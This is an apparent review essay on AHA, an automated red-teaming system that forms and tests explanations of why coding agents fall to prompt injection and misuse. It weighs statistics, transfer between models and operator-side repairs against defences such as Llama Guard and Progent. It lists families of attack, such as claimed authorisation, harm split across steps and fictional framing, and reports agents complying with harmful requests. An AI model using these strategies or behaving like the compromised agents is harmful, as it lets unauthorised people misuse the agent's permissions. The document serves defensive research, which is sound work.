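Before each attack, AHA records its explanation and the result that would falsify it. If the explanation is that the target trusts claims of ownership, then a target that checks ownership counts as evidence against it. If AHA wrote its explanations afterwards, it could fit one to any outcome. When the target complied, AHA could plausibly credit the ownership claim, the polite tone or the urgency of the request. When the target refused, AHA could decide that the claim had been too weak and still hold that the target trusts such claims.

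*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Experiments on AI agents are quick and cheap, so researchers can easily try many versions and report only the one that worked.

However, a falsifier can expose only the error it describes. An agent that would perform the action for anyone who asked would never verify ownership, so the explanation would pass every test even though the claim of ownership made no difference. A stricter falsifier would be that the agent also complies when the request doesn't claim ownership.

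Mao and colleagues publish one detailed case from each collection. In all three cases, the falsifiers mostly describe ways for the attack to fail, such as the agent refusing, asking for confirmation, or doing something harmless instead. Few of these can have happened when an attack succeeds, so "confirmed" may mean little more than that the attack succeeded. But the reflector sometimes rejected the explanation of a successful attack. With DeepSeek under Codex, it rejected several on AgentHazard because the agent had complied for an unrelated reason.

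### When AHA keeps an explanation

AHA keeps an explanation if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from an attack that succeeded, and a score of 0.6 or more:

score = (confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2)

Inconclusive tests do not count.

| Confirmations | Conclusive tests | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | No |
| 8 | 8 | 9/10 = 0.90 | Yes |

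The added 1 and 2 pull the score towards one half when there are few tests. Without them, 3 out of 3 would score the same as 8 out of 8, and 3 out of 5 would just pass. The requirement of a successful attack is met only if the judge counted a success and the reflector did not overrule it. Mao and colleagues added this safeguard because the AgentHazard judge sometimes counts a refusal as harmful when the agent has only looked around the system.

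The rule is still lenient. Suppose an explanation is useless and each test has a one-half chance of confirming it. The chance of at least three confirmations in four tests, which is enough to pass, is 5/16, or about 31%. If AHA continues testing the explanation and keeps it as soon as it qualifies, the chance of passing within eight tests is about 47%.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes a system of agents that limits this risk with e-values. An e-value measures the evidence against an explanation being useless, and it remains valid however long testing continues. For example, suppose tests confirm a useless explanation 50% of the time and a true one 90% of the time. Each confirmation then multiplies the e-value by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each falsification multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A tester who waits for the e-value to reach 20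 has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a useless explanation. Three confirmations with no falsifications bring the e-value to only about 5.8, and eight bring it to about 110.

The result depends heavily on how often a useless explanation would pass a test. In the setting of the ownership example, 74% of AHA's attacks during the search succeeded. If tests confirmed a useless explanation that often, eight confirmations in a row would give an e-value of only (0.9/0.74)⁸, or about 4.8. The real rate is unknown because AHA designed every one of those attacks around an explanation. AHA also kept 16 explanations in that setting, so one of them could easily have had a long run of confirmations by luck.

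### Eight families of weakness

Across the 18 settings, AHA kept 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families.

| Family | Explanations | Confirmations | Falsifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authorisation | 29 | 131 | 33 |
| Harm split across steps | 23 | 120 | 9 |
| Cover of a harmless purpose | 19 | 92 | 9 |
| Pretext of routine work | 17 | 76 | 10 |
| Hijacking the task's own goal | 12 | 65 | 9 |
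| Faked sign of trust | 9 | 41 | 10 |
| Manipulated outcome | 6 | 37 | 4 |
| Fictional framing | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| **Total** | **117** | **574** | **85** |

About 13% of the conclusive tests were falsifications, but AHA's hypotheses may have been wrong more often than that, because the totals cover only explanations that AHA kept, and the rule removes those with many falsifications. AHA also recorded 269 ideas that did not work.

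The rejected ideas help narrow down the kept ones. Mao and colleagues report that attacks worked when they gave the agent something it had to deal with, such as a step to complete or an obstacle to the user's task, and usually failed when they merely asserted something, such as that a message came from a trusted sender. This does compare kinds of attack, although AHA did not assign them to the same cases at random.

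Claimed authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 settings, and fictional framing in only two. Mao and colleagues measured the similarity of two settings by dividing the number of families found in both by the number found in either. The average was 0.35 over all pairs of settings, and 0.51 for pairs that differed only in the agent. The families are not sharply separate, since explanations from the same family averaged 0.28 on a measure of similarity in meaning and those from different families averaged 0.22.

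Some families may also reflect how the tests were set up. AgentHazard's cases combine steps that look harmless separately, and AHA had to deliver its attacks there in three to seven messages, so it is unsurprising that harm split across steps became the second-largest family. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found the same problem in another collection of attacks. Replies from online services carried the attack in 84.9% of the successful runs they could classify, but also in 84.6% of the tasks, so the 84.9% mostly reflected how the collection was built.

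The missing authorisation is also partly a product of the tests. Mao and colleagues ran both agents with approval prompts switched off, so no person had to confirm each action. On AgentHazard, the user is the attacker and would presumably have approved everything. But against a prompt injection, an approval prompt could have provided the independent check whose absence, AHA reported, made the attack possible.

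### Success on cases the search had not used

To test whether the explanations helped on new cases, Mao and colleagues set aside 90 cases from AgentHazard, 56 from AgentDyn and 98 from DTap. For each case, a model chose one of the kept explanations and wrote a single attack, without feedback or a second try. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest other search method. Success rates ranged from 77.4% on AgentHazard under Claude Code to 20.2% on AgentDyn under Codex.

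AHA also sent fewer attacks to the targets during its search, 1,228 in all. But several agents worked on each one, so this count understates how much computation the search used.

The choice of models also favoured AHA, which used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of its rivals searched with Qwen 3.7 Max. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen 3.7 Max running AHA against DeepSeek.

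| Test cases | AHA on Qwen | Best rival on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| AgentDyn | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| DTap | 53.1% | 52.0% |

The difference is one case out of 98 on DTap and six out of 56 on AgentDyn. Much of the 14.2-point lead in the main test may therefore come from the stronger model. DTap's published attacks were also competitive with AHA's.

As with AutoDAN-Turbo's stored strategies, success on a new case does not show that the explanation was true, because each record also contains a general description of how to attack, which may be enough on its own. Mao and colleagues could test this by pairing the description with an explanation from a different record and measuring how far the success rate falls.

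One published example suggests that an attack can succeed even when part of the explanation behind it is wrong. AHA explained that the agent judged each change to a software release process separately, and so missed that together they removed a required security check. AHA added that the agent's guard against sending data out would not react, because no data left the system. It confirmed the explanation four times. On a new case, the model chose this explanation and wrote an attack that did send data out, and the attack succeeded. This fits the idea that the agent judges each step separately, but suggests that the remark about outgoing data was wrong or irrelevant. The success rate counts this case the same as one where the whole explanation was right.

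### What each part of the loop adds

Mao and colleagues also removed parts of AHA and repeated the search. The figures below are average success rates on new cases across the three models.

| Cases and agent | Full AHA | Without falsifiers | Without repeated confirmation | Without the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, Claude Code | 77.4% | 58.9% | 74.4% | 64.1% |
| AgentHazard, Codex | 74.8% | 51.9% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
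| AgentDyn, Claude Code | 25.0% | 19.6% | 18.5% | 22.0% |
| AgentDyn, Codex | 20.2% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 20.2% |
| DTap, Claude Code | 47.6% | 37.1% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| DTap, Codex | 36.7% | 23.5% | 33.0% | 32.7% |

Removing the falsifiers lowered the rate in all 18 settings, by 13.36 points on average. This is strong evidence that the screening helps, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of stating the reason first. Without falsifiers, AHA accepted the attacks the judge marked as successful without checking whether they fitted the stated reason, so the experiment removed both the check and the advance commitment to a test. A more precise comparison would keep the reflector's check but let AHA write the falsifier after seeing the result.

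Requiring three confirmations before keeping an explanation helped less. When AHA kept an explanation after its first success, the average rate fell by about four points. The smaller effect is consistent with three confirmations being only slightly harder to get by chance than one when most attacks succeed anyway.

Removing the critic reduced AHA's success much more on new cases than during the search. On AgentHazard with MiniMax under Claude Code, the attack success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%. On new cases, the rate fell from 75.6% to 57.8%, and the number of explanations that led to at least one success fell from ten to seven. Without the critic, AHA apparently kept more ideas that worked only on the cases where it found them.

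The critic made much less difference outside AgentHazard, and in a few settings the success rate was slightly higher without it. One possible reason is that the benchmarks judge success differently. AgentHazard uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, and one of the critic's tasks is to spot attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. AgentDyn and DTap use programs to check what the agent did, which makes such errors less likely.

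### Where the explanations transfer and where they fail

An explanation that identifies a real weakness should work wherever the enabling condition holds. Mao and colleagues tested this by applying explanations from one setting to another.

The explanations transferred fairly well between models. On AgentHazard under Claude Code, explanations found on one model achieved on average 88% of the success rate of those found on the target model itself. MiniMax's explanations did badly on Kimi, with a success rate of 43.3% compared with 71.1% for Kimi's own. DeepSeek's explanations did better on MiniMax than MiniMax's own, with 86.7% compared with 75.6%. AHA's search may have missed weaknesses in MiniMax that it found in DeepSeek, or the DeepSeek search may have produced better general attacks.

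Moving explanations between Claude Code and Codex cost six to nine points. Moving them between collections of cases gave more varied results.

| Explanations from | Used on | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | AgentHazard | 53.7% |
| AgentHazard | DTap, direct misuse | 49.6% |
| AgentHazard | DTap, prompt injection | 28.1% |
| AgentDyn | DTap, direct misuse | 42.6% |
| AgentDyn | DTap, prompt injection | 41.8% |
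| DTap | AgentDyn | 7.7% |

The clearest failure is in the last row. AHA's own AgentDyn explanations succeeded 25.0% of the time under the same agent, although AgentDyn is hard for every method. Mao and colleagues suggest that many DTap explanations depend on services that keep a lasting record of changes, and that this condition doesn't carry over to AgentDyn. This is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. With each explanation, AHA stores a prediction of where else it will work, and comparing those predictions with the outcomes would be a fairer test.

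Combining two related explanations in one attack also had mixed results compared with choosing a single explanation for each case. With MiniMax as the target, combining them raised the success rate by 4.4 points on AgentHazard and 6.1 on DTap, but lowered it by 7.1 points on AgentDyn, a difference of four cases out of 56.

### Repairing the enabling condition

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which someone without permission gets an agent to use its permissions for them. On this view, filtering out malicious text leaves the underlying problem in place, because the agent can still act on any text that gets through.

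Mao and colleagues designed one repair for each of the seven families that occurred in the new AgentHazard attacks. The repair for claimed authorisation requires permission from the system's operator before any privileged change, whatever the user claims. The repair for harm split across steps compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with what the task allows. The repair for fictional framing applies the ordinary rules even if the request calls the action a simulation. They finalised the repairs before the evaluation, then replayed the same 540 attacks, 90 for each combination of model and agent, with all the repairs in place. They also replayed the attacks separately with three general defences.

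| Defence | Success under Claude Code | Success under Codex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Prompt Guard, a small filter for jailbreaks | 69.3% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| An instruction to refuse harm and verify authorisation | 65.9% | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, a language model that screens messages | 48.9% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| The repairs together | 36.7% | 33.3% | 35.0% |

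The repairs cut the success rate by 41.11 points and left it 14.44 points lower than Llama Guard did. They did better than Llama Guard in four of the six combinations of model and agent, and slightly worse with Kimi under Claude Code and DeepSeek under Codex.

The repairs also had information from the operator about which actions and resources the task allowed, whereas the general defences, Prompt Guard and Llama Guard, could only read messages. A strict permission system designed without AHA's explanations might have done as well, and comparing the repairs with one would have been a better test of whether the explanations helped.

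How well the repairs worked varied widely between families. The repair for harm split across steps cut successes from 192 to 67 out of 253 attacks, while the repair for fictional framing cut them only from 24 to 18 out of 28. Claimed authorisation is AHA's largest family, but the model chose it for only 18 of the 540 attacks, so there is little direct evidence about the repair for the ownership example. Twelve of those 18 attacks succeeded before the repair and five afterwards.

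About a third of all the attacks still worked with every repair in place, although an attack should fail once its enabling condition is gone. Some repairs may have only partly removed the condition. In other cases, AHA may have named a condition that the attack did not need.

### Attackers who know about the repairs

Mao and colleagues wrote the 540 attacks before adding the repairs and did not change them afterwards. A real attacker could study the repairs and look for a way round them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted its attacks to twelve published defences. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

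Those defences were meant to make the model resist attacks or to detect malicious text. AHA's repairs instead act when the agent uses a tool, so persuading the model is not enough for an attack to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues tested a similar defence, Progent, against an attacker who knew about it. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. It reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and attacks adapted to it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

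This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a few tasks. The adapted attack presented the harmful action as already authorised, to fool the language model that updates Progent's list. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that this softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not test attacks that do harm using only permitted actions, which no permission check would stop.

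AHA would suit this test well. Mao and colleagues could rerun the whole loop on the repaired agents and tell the hypothesiser how the repairs work. If AHA quickly found new explanations in the same families, the repairs would have blocked particular attacks without removing the weakness.

### The cost to ordinary work

Mao and colleagues measured only how often attacks succeeded against the repaired agents, so the cost of the repairs to ordinary work is unknown.

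Li and colleagues show how much a defence can reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks. Their AgentDyn tasks require an agent to change its plans as it works and to follow helpful instructions it finds on the way, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. When not under attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. Progent did not reliably choose the right permissions when there were many tools, and it blocked nearly all the useful ones. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance, stopped every attack on all four models shown, but no tasks were completed.

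How much permission limits reduce task completion depends on the tasks and the model. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, where agents also faced attacks, Progent lowered the share of completed tasks from 45.2% to 27.1%. AHA's repairs might cause a smaller drop, because the operator supplies the permissions and no model has to guess them. But someone then has to write permissions for every task, including for actions that turn out to be necessary only once the task is underway. Mao and colleagues already used AgentDyn as a source of attacks, and its ordinary tasks would have been a demanding test for the repairs.

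### Whether "confirmed" means caused

AHA's reflector decides whether an explanation was right by reading the record of a finished run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that this cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Stating the explanation before the attack does not solve this problem. Every attack that tests the ownership explanation includes a claim of ownership, and AHA's loop doesn't require a matching run without one. After eight confirmations, we know that the agent complied eight times when someone claimed ownership, but not how often it would have complied without the claim.

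Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed comparison starts from a saved state partway through an agent's run. The tester changes only the part of the agent's history that the explanation names, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with an unchanged run. In the ownership example, the tester could replace the claim with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The tester could also keep the wording but present it as coming from a tool instead of the user, to test whether the claim's source affects the agent's behavior.

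A saved state can leave out information that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. Continuing from a saved copy produced different events from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when failures were rare, and in 20 when they were more common. The copies had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it made all 24 match. Copies of the same state had always matched each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the fault.

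Agents also vary by chance, so one comparison is not enough. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) changes one step of a run, repeats the rest many times, and measures how far the outcomes shift. The method can also divide credit between steps that work together. Suppose the quiz chatbot reveals the word only when someone both poses as the organiser and mentions Friday. Removing either one stops the leak, so a simple removal test would give each full credit. Shah instead averages each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added, which gives each half. In an artificial example with two interacting steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. Shah has tested it only on artificial examples.

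It would also help to know how often the reflector confirms a false explanation. To measure this, testers would need a set of attacks with known causes, much as *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 ordinary failures with planted errors.

The repairs are better evidence than the reflector's labels, because Mao and colleagues changed the target and ran identical attacks from the same starting state. But the repairs test what made the attack possible more than they test the full explanation. An authorisation check stops an unauthorised action whether the agent believed the ownership claim, ignored it or would have obeyed anyone.

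Testing both parts requires four versions of the experiment, one for each combination of the ownership claim and the authorisation check being present or absent, with each version repeated many times. If the claim matters, the agent without the check will comply more often when the claim is present. If it complies just as often without the claim, AHA's account of why the attack worked is wrong, though the check may still be worth installing.
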